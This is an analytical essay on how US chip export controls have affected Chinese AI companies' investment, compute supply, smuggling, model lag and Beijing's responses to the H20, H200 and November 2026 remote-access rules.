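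What the companies did during the delays is better evidence than the delays themselves. Moonshot stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, and Z.ai partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Companies that were giving up would have had little reason to do these things. The delay to GLM-5.5 also can't be explained by chips alone, because one of Reuters' sources partly blamed American developers, who had made their models harder to distil. Companies also rarely announce when they start or cancel a training run, so outsiders usually see only a late release.

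Research topics are another clue, because a developer short of chips can assign more people to getting more out of them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted more than American research towards compressing models and running them efficiently after the 2022 controls.

They also counted how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied large language model projects to build on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. Comparing the two countries removes trends that affected both equally, but it does not prove that the controls caused the difference. Copying a project also takes little effort, so the research shift is better evidence that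 people are still trying. Even so, they would have reason to want cheaper models if chips were plentiful.

### Signs that prove little

A company might distil other companies' models whether it was giving up or racing harder, because distillation needs much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. A discouraged company might settle for copying, one short of chips might have no alternative, and an escalating one would use every shortcut it could find. Even companies with no interest in the race would distil to save money. Constantin recounts that when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta. The switch shows that Moonshot still wanted a better model, but not whether it wanted to lead or only to stay close behind. Its own pretraining would be better evidence of its ambitions.

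Limits on researchers' travel are just as ambiguous. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chinese authorities told some senior AI and chip specialists that their families also needed permission to go abroad. China imposed wider exit bans the same month, which *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) links to industrial and technological security. A government would want to keep its best engineers whether it was racing or its engineers were leaving because the race looked lost.

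The practice is also old. 정's article notes that China already restricted university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI firm, for $2 billion. Beijing later made Meta undo the purchase. Concern about foreign takeovers could therefore explain the new limits even if chip controls played no part.

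Chip counts can mislead because chips can sit unused. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run data centres. It suggests, while acknowledging that the evidence is weak, that the controls may have persuaded China's leaders that data centres mattered, and that state-owned firms then bought chips to please them. If so, some of the growth in installed chips would look like escalation in the statistics but add little to China's ability to compete.

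Spending can be a misleading sign of whether China is giving up or racing harder. Controls can raise chip prices, so a laggard's purchases can fall far more than its spending. The timing of spending can mislead too. Ganglani reports that Tencent's capital expenditure rose 527% in the third quarter of 2026. A single figure like that could mean a larger long-term commitment or a rush to buy before the rules tightened.

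Chinese chip factories had already stocked up on foreign equipment in this way. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the chief executives of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, warned in July 2024 that these customers would probably soon cut back because they were struggling to absorb what they had bought. A drop in purchases after stockpiling can look like giving up, even if the buyer's long-term plans haven't changed.

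Research budgets are similarly hard to interpret. CSIS found that research spending by China's eight largest listed makers of chipmaking equipment grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat less quickly after 2021. Growth may have slowed because the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut these companies off from foreign parts and expertise, or because their customers had filled their factories with stockpiled foreign tools and temporarily needed fewer Chinese ones. CSIS considers both explanations plausible and says the data cannot show which is right. State funding is no easier to interpret without knowing what Beijing had already planned to spend.

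Ambitious targets are weak evidence of racing harder, because they are easy to announce and some are older than the controls. China's 2015 industrial roadmap called for domestic extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before 2030. Lowering a target is more informative, because it disappoints investors or superiors, but it doesn't show whether the company lacks chips or ambition.

### A worked example

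Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how two imperfect signs can be useful together. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the final probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose an observer thinks discouragement, escalation and rationing are equally likely, then learns that a cloud company has cut its data-centre plans and that domestic chips have a long queue. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

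| | Discouragement | Escalation | Rationing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a data-centre cut | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a long queue | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance of both | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Final probability | 11% | 13% | 76% |

The cut alone would make discouragement and rationing equally likely, at 46% each, while the queue alone would make escalation and rationing equally likely, at 47% each. Only rationing makes both observations likely, so together they are fairly strong evidence for it. Even an observer who initially gave discouragement a 60% probability and the other two 20% each would end up giving rationing 63% and discouragement 27%.

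In the example, a company that wants to expand but can't get the chips counts as rationed, because its data centre would shrink too. Some of the 76% therefore belongs to companies that are trying harder than before. To tell them apart from companies that only want to carry out their old plans, we would need more evidence, such as how many chips each company has ordered and when it wants them delivered.

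Leaving out an explanation affects the result more. For example, a weak economy could cause the cut while a worldwide memory shortage caused the queue. If unrelated causes were added as a fourth explanation, with the same starting probability as each of the other three and a 0.4 probability of producing each observation, they would end at 23% and rationing would drop to 59%. Rationing would still be the most likely explanation, but by a much smaller margin.

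The calculation also treats the cut and the queue as independent under each explanation. But a rationed company may cut its plans because of the queue, so the two would tend to occur together, and 76% is probably a little low. Counting the same evidence twice is a worse mistake. China Economic Review and Wallstreetcn, for example, both repeat a single Reuters report on chip prices. An observer who mistook one report of a queue for two separate ones would put discouragement at 2% instead of 11%.

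### Why China cannot have a single score

The same controls may discourage Chinese model developers and encourage Chinese chipmakers, because the two groups are in separate but linked contests, one to build AI models and the other to sell AI chips in a market now protected from Nvidia.

According to Huxiu, Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its difficulties in China's data-centre market were helping competitors win customers and software developers. Money is the most direct link between the two contests. If Tencent moved half of a 30-billion-yuan budget from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers, it would go without 15 billion yuan's worth of Nvidia hardware, and those suppliers would gain the same amount in orders. AsiaOne names Huawei and Enflame, a Tencent-backed chipmaker, among the likely winners.

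Software also connects the contests. DeepSeek has published tools that let programmers use one set of commands for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, which makes switching easier for later developers. Huawei could therefore keep some of the benefit it gained from the controls even after they end.

Two common claims about the controls are compatible because one concerns AI development and the other concerns chipmaking. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* presents both: that the controls impose a large extra cost on China's AI development, and that they have greatly accelerated its drive for self-sufficiency in chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* likewise describes an "all-out effort" by China to develop its own chips. Chipmakers could be making that effort even as the companies that use the chips scale back their plans.

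The clearest example of escalation is the campaign that YMTC, a memory chipmaker, began in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain. It occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. CSIS points out that no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time. The company could still buy American equipment, so rationing cannot explain the campaign, and a discouraged company would hardly have assigned so many people to it. The likely motive was fear of future controls, so comparing YMTC before and after it came under controls would miss part of their effect.

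CSIS also stresses that wanting to make more chips does not guarantee making them. Chinese designers now face a shortage of factories to produce their chips. AsiaOne reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the November 2026 rules and was steering them towards much older production methods. SMIC has had trouble expanding. The protected market gives chip designers a reason to try harder, but for now it may leave them with more customers than they can supply.

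The Chinese state has an interest in both chipmaking and AI development, and it sometimes sacrifices one for the other. A customs freeze on Nvidia chips protects Huawei's sales but deprives model developers of hardware they would buy. An observer who treated China as a single player might conclude from the freeze that the country had lost interest in AI. Assessing the two industries separately would show that the government is backing its chipmakers even though this hurts developers.

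### Statements made for effect

Chinese officials, executives and founders know that Washington, Beijing and investors are listening. American officials would have a reason to drop the controls if they believed the controls only made China try harder. Beijing therefore benefits from sounding defiant whether or not Chinese companies are struggling, so official confidence is weak evidence of effort.

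In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that his worries about the controls had eased. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Ren said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Huawei depends on state support and gains from Nvidia's absence, so Ren would have had good reason to sound confident whether or not he believed what he said.

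Complaints about the controls are sometimes more credible, because they can work against the speaker. AI Frontiers quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying in 2024 that "money has never been the problem" and that the problem was bans on advanced chips. A founder trying to persuade Washington to lift the bans would do better to call them useless. But the complaint might win him more help from Beijing, and it gives his company an excuse if its next model disappoints.

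On a call with investors in November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's T-Head chips could already support the training of very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so praise for its chips could raise the share price. Ganglani reports that Wu also warned on the call that growth in cloud revenue might slow to between 30% and 45%. The forecast deserves more weight than the claim about the chips because it could only disappoint shareholders, although blaming American rules for slower growth is more comfortable than blaming management.

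Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions, according to The Standard, and some rent servers when they can't afford to buy them. Their published accounts may therefore understate the computing power they use. Low visible effort may also be a tactic to keep the country in the lead relaxed. An observer who counted only the hardware that Chinese companies admit to owning could easily conclude, wrongly, that China was giving up.

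## Has Chinese AI effort risen or fallen since 2022?

Chinese AI effort has risen in absolute terms since 2022. Chinese companies spend more on AI, run more chips and release far better models. American companies have also expanded quickly, from a much larger base. Chinese companies are far behind them in money and computing power but only months behind in model quality.

### Money

Tencent's annual results provide one of the few long series on spending. Its capital expenditure fell from about 33 billion yuan in 2021 to 18 billion in 2022, recovered to 24 billion in 2023 and then more than tripled to 77 billion in 2024. Most of 2022 had passed before the October controls, so they can't explain most of that year's fall. The jump in 2024 came more than a year after the controls took effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they discouraged investment. It doesn't prove escalation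 either, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave cloud companies everywhere a reason to buy AI chips.

In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent's spending fell to about 13 billion yuan, roughly a quarter less than a year earlier. Executives blamed the supply of AI chips and said the company's AI strategy had not changed. The 527% rise Tencent reported for the third quarter of 2026 started from this unusually low base, but it still implies spending of about 80 billion yuan in three months, more than in all of 2024. The fall and later jump in spending fit a shortage of chips better than a loss of commitment to AI.

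Alibaba's investment has grown much faster than its total sales. Chan's Associated Press report puts revenue for July to September 2026 at almost 272 billion yuan, up 10%. Capital expenditure rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan, or about 19% of revenue, compared with 13% a year earlier. But revenue from Alibaba's cloud business, which uses most of the new hardware, rose 53%. Investment grew only slightly faster than cloud sales, and much of the increase may therefore reflect more customers.

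American companies still spend far more. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. At its latest quarterly pace, Alibaba would spend about $30 billion a year, well above its plan's annual average but less than 5% of the four American companies' total.

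The two sides are closer in growth rate than in total spending. The investment firm Bridgewater estimated that the four American companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their 2026 plans meant an increase of nearly 60%, about the same as Alibaba's. If both sides keep growing at that rate, the ratio between them will stay the same, but the gap in dollars will grow by nearly 60% a year.

Figures for the whole Chinese industry are less reliable. They depend partly on estimates because ByteDance is private and does not publish accounts as listed companies do. For example, an opinion piece in DC Journal cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese cloud providers would raise capital expenditure by 65% in 2025, to support an investment of $70 billion.

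Capital expenditure can also rise without any change in effort. Rent usually counts as a running cost, so a company that stops renting servers abroad and buys its own will report higher capital expenditure even if it uses no more computing power than before.

### Chips

Nobody publishes an official count of China's AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up known shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated use of Western cloud services to get about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a mixed stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. A second ChinaTalk article estimated that China's AI workloads would need 2.8 million. This second estimate adds only limited support to the first, because it relied more on guesswork and its author already knew the first result.

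Most of this stock must date from after the controls, since Nvidia had only just begun selling the H100 when they took effect. The number of chips available to Chinese companies has therefore risen a great deal, though outsiders can measure some sources of those chips better than others.

**Chinese chips.** Some Chinese-made hardware is easier to check because large data centres are visible from space. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to identify the cooling units on four buildings. They estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that calculated that the computers inside could draw up to 286 megawatts. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the mix of chips the company was selling four months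 before the building opened.

By this method, the three buildings in operation hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's computing power.

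Comparing single sites could exaggerate the gap if China spreads its chips across more sites, but Huawei's total sales are also small. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Each has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so together they equal roughly 690,000 H100s, compared with the equivalent of about 1.1 million at Colossus 2 alone.

Epoch's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. The Institute for Progress opposes chip sales to China, and a low estimate of Chinese production supports its case, but even Epoch's higher figure leaves Huawei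 far short of replacing Nvidia.

**Legal imports.** Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The American company was still in first place after more than three years of controls, although they had weakened the chips that China could buy. But market share doesn't measure how much computing power was sold, because a company may need several weak chips to replace one good one.

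**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman of the research firm SemiAnalysis calculate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That is about five times the power capacity of the Horinger buildings, and Nvidia's chips do more computation per watt than Huawei's.

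Trade records provide some of the evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. SemiAnalysis found an even larger mismatch with Taiwan, where the Chinese figure was 75 times the Taiwanese one. Much of the gap with Taiwan has an innocent explanation, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first sent. A Taiwanese server that travelled through Malaysia would therefore count only in the Chinese figure.

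The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines, and the team concludes that at least $11 billion of AI hardware followed such routes in 2026. The prices are persuasive evidence of what the shipments contained, but SemiAnalysis keeps much of its other data for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't check the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

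**Rented chips.** Hutong estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the November 2026 rules, the Institute for Progress expected this rented capacity to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. Chan reports that the 2.8 million could be about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies that the Institute expected a total of more than eight million. *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) describes companies hurrying to rent capacity just before the rules changed.

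Rented computing power is the hardest kind to count, because a cloud provider may not know who the final user is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. China can't have rented all of them, but the market is so large that an estimate of one million could be far off.

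### How much the leaks matter

If the central estimates for smuggled and rented chips are right, the two together supplied roughly half the computing power Chinese companies used. (The estimates are for different dates, so this is only a rough figure.) The controls were therefore much weaker in practice than on paper, and China's behaviour between 2022 and 2026 is a poor guide to how it would respond to a ban that worked.

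*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, estimates that the United States would have about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027 if smuggling, remote access and licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 continued. Strict action against the first two and an end to the H200 sales would raise that to 12 times. The Institute for Progress estimates an advantage of 21 to 49 times in a year with no exports or smuggling, but it counts only chips made in 2026, while Rhodium includes those already installed.

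The leaks also weaken the case that the controls discouraged anyone, since smuggled chips take effort to obtain and the buyer risks losing them.

### Queues

Kok and colleagues report that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. The wait is better evidence of unmet demand for AI hardware, because the capacity figure covers all of SMIC's factories, many of which make simple chips for cars and household goods.

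SMIC has also been expanding. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that SMIC's monthly capacity grew from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers in the year to September 2026. Its factories stayed almost full even after growing by about a tenth, so it clearly has enough customers. But the queue for AI chips might last even if SMIC added more capacity, because Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

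The shortage also affects users. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions when it nearly ran out of server capacity. Moonshot was turning away paying customers, so weak demand can't have held back its purchases of computing power.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Many leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download. Researchers often use open-weight models as a proxy for China's progress, but the proxy is imperfect because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

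*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model scored at least as well to the day the open-weight model became available to download. The scores come from an index designed to compare models released years apart.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
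| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

Each of the three Chinese models came closer to the frontier than the one before, and the best of them was well ahead of Amazon's. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December, but its lag had grown only because 29 days had passed since its release. This measure of lag grows by a day every day until a better model appears, so a report published just after a Chinese release will always make China look closer to the frontier than one published just before.

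Other measurements give longer lags. In an index from Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that a model can complete half the time. But it also finds that this length is doubling faster for open models (every 3.9 months) than for closed ones (every 5.5 months), which would mean that open models are catching up.

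*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten when they are private. Developers can train on public questions or on similar material, so the private tests are probably a better guide to general ability. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

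These figures do not establish that the gap is widening. Epoch's average has grown by a month, while Raschka's figures for Chinese releases have fallen by half. Predictions of a wider gap are mostly based on what the restrictions of November 2026 might do to future models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be as long as nine months. Tao's article in the state-run Global Times quotes a Chinese industry analyst who expects the gap to last "for quite some time", a notable admission in a newspaper that usually stresses China's progress.

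### Why a large compute gap produces a small model gap

A country can train one very good model with fewer chips than its rival has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips to match leading American training runs of around 100,000 chips, despite having far fewer in total. ChinaTalk estimates that a run on 100,000 H100s would use less than 4% of China's computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect an entire AI industry more easily than a single training run. A chip shortage would first limit how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers a company can serve. CSIS expects China to find it harder to match American runs by 2030 if a single run comes to need millions of chips.

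Chinese developers also use their hardware more efficiently. The bank UBS estimates that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones (Li, 2026, *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*). The best Chinese providers reportedly keep their chips busy more than 70% of the time, compared with an industry norm of 40% to 50%. That would let them do about one and a half times as much work with the same chips, which isn't enough to offset a sixfold disadvantage.

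Distillation probably explains part of the low training cost. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and tasks, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to give answers similar to the rest. The American company that built the stronger model has already paid for the failed experiments and long training runs, so the Chinese company pays only for the questions and a much shorter round of training.

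Distillation can hide a growing compute gap. Suppose an American laboratory uses 100 units of computing power to develop a new ability, and a Chinese laboratory has only 20 units available over the same period. Working alone, the Chinese laboratory would need five times as long. If distillation takes only 10 units, it can have the ability within a few months of the American release, and it could still do so if its computing power were halved. The lag would depend on how quickly it could collect the American model's answers and retrain, and very little on its supply of chips.

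If American companies managed to block distillation, the Chinese laboratory in the example would have only its own 20 units, and its lag of a few months could quickly become much longer even if it spent as much as before. The small gap in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the controls failed, and a wider gap in 2027 would be poor evidence that Chinese developers had stopped trying.

It is unclear how much Chinese models owe to distillation, since the companies involved have little reason to disclose it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urges the US government to disrupt Chinese distillation and tighten chip controls. It knows in detail how customers use its models, but it would gain from weaker competitors. Distillation could explain why Chinese models lag further on private tests, because a model that has learned from another's answers may do worse on unfamiliar problems. Training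 on material similar to public tests would produce the same pattern.

### What Chinese AI leaders say

Chinese executives have complained about chips for years, and Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly acknowledged shortages. In remarks leaked from a question-and-answer session with investors, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reportedly estimated that it takes about four of Huawei's chips to match one of Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates a ratio of 4.5 to 5.1 for Huawei's newer 950 series, so Liang was, if anything, slightly generous to Huawei. His estimate suggests that DeepSeek sees Chinese chips as a usable but costly substitute.

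At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American laboratories within three to five years at no more than 20%. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening. He had good reason to sound more confident, because Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong only days before. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes the general mood that month as more down-to-earth than China's public image in AI suggests.

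Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful at the same event. Yao thought it quite likely that a Chinese company would become the world leader within three to five years, but named chip production, including lithography machines, as a main obstacle. The disagreement between Lin and Yao suggests that Chinese companies view their chances differently.

Lin also said that American laboratories could devote large amounts of computing power to the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers. A company short of chips may therefore do less ambitious research even if its researchers are as eager as ever.

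Contest theory predicts that a 20% chance of winning would discourage a competitor, yet Alibaba invested 60% more in July to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. One likely reason is that second place is still lucrative. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies are running several AI races at once and care more about efficient models, wide adoption and uses in the physical world. He attributed this partly to the shortage of chips and capital and partly to Beijing's own priorities. If he is right, the controls may have changed Chinese companies' goals more than their effort.

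## How did China react when the controls were loosened or tightened?

Chinese AI investment grew between 2022 and 2026, but chatbots also became popular, chip prices rose and Beijing pursued its own industrial plans, so the long-term trend can't isolate the effect of the controls. A sudden rule change is a better test because those other causes change little within a few weeks. If a company's investment grows 60% a year for reasons unrelated to the controls, it grows about 4% a month and less than 1% a week. A much bigger change in the two weeks after an announcement is probably related to it.

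Washington has both tightened and loosened the controls. If tighter controls make China try harder, looser ones should let it relax, and if both happened, it would be hard to explain as coincidence.

These tests can still mislead. Companies act early when they expect a rule, so the weeks just before it are not a normal baseline. Leaks make it unclear when people learned of the change, and other news may break in the same week. A few weeks is long enough to see orders, loans and speeches, but not whether a company builds a data centre.

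### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip designed for that market. In July Nvidia announced that American officials had promised to grant licences, but sales did not recover. Nvidia's accounts show H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the restriction stopped them, and only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. This suggests that a shortage of chips was not the only thing shaping China's response.

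On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in its H20 chip, hidden ways to spy through the chip or disable it. Nvidia denied that there were any. In August officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Customs officers also stepped up their checks on Nvidia chips that autumn.

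Beijing's guidance probably explains only part of the drop. Tencent said in May 2025 that it already had a strong stockpile of chips, so some customers may have needed few H20s by the summer. The American terms were also unsettled in August, when Washington asked for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, which has six to seven times the H20's computing power, and Washington wanted a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into the regulations in January. The conditions in the Federal Register limited Nvidia's shipments to China and Macau to half the number of chips it shipped to US customers, and required buyers to screen remote users. Reuters reported the same week that Chinese customs officers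 had told agents the H200 could not enter the country.

By May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which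 lacks the electricity to run them.

On 5 November 2026 Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, citing two unnamed people (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, but Beijing had not approved imports in volume. If Reuters's sources and Kessler were both right, nearly all of the chips reached Hong Kong within four months.

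An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing power, so the stock amounts to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly less than the combined processing power of all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. The stock would add more than a fifth to China's total computing power, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

Chinese companies wanted the hardware. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the American rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Buyers often order more than they need during a shortage, so real demand may be lower, but discouraged companies would be unlikely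 to place such orders. Beijing therefore caused part of China's chip shortage in autumn 2026.

### Why did Beijing refuse the chips?

One possible motive is to protect Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that in July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be less than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Beijing was thus allowing Nvidia chips for training, which Chinese chips do worst, while steering inference, which they can handle, to Chinese chipmakers.

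But by November SMIC's factories were running at almost full capacity, and buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Huawei would have lost few sales if China had let in the H200s then, so protecting this year's sales can't fully explain why China refused them.

Fear of dependence explains more of the refusal. Developers who work on Nvidia chips write their software for Nvidia's tools, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei later. Washington had also restricted the H20, permitted it again and asked for a share of the revenue, all within five months. This gave Beijing good reason not to let its AI industry rely on the next American offer. If this was the motive, the refusal was a form of escalation, because Beijing gave up computing power in the short term to build a chip industry that Washington could not cut off.

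Security worries are harder to reconcile with what Beijing did. Officials who believed the H200 contained a back door would be unlikely to let the country's largest internet companies each install 10,000 of the chips and train models on them. Such worries could still explain a narrower ban on using the chips in government offices or power grids.

Beijing may also have been bargaining. It turned down the H20, and within months Washington offered the far better H200. The refusal may not have caused the offer, but Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that holding out had worked. Still, if Beijing had wanted the H200s only for bargaining, it would not have needed separate policies for training and inference, so it was more likely trying mainly to limit dependence on American chips and protect domestic chipmakers. Bargaining may still have affected the timing.

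Loosening the controls did not make China relax its drive for self-sufficiency in chips. The controls may have permanently changed Beijing's priorities, or Beijing may have wanted its own chips all along. The H20 and H200 episodes are consistent with both explanations.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that export controls barred them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

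The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, closed most of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China, or to a subsidiary of one. The same applies to companies based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo.

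Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A training run of two million chip-hours would take nearly 16 weeks on 760 chips, compared with six weeks on 2,000. Chinese developers can still rent enough chips for experiments and small models, but far fewer than the 100,000 in a leading American training run. The rule treats data centres networked to work together as a single data centre, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among them.

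Other provisions affect how quickly the rule will be felt and by whom:

- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".
- Officials review applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban.
- Recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. This spares an important part of ByteDance's and Alibaba's business.
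- Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

Chinese companies can also still rent capacity inside the United States, according to *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026).

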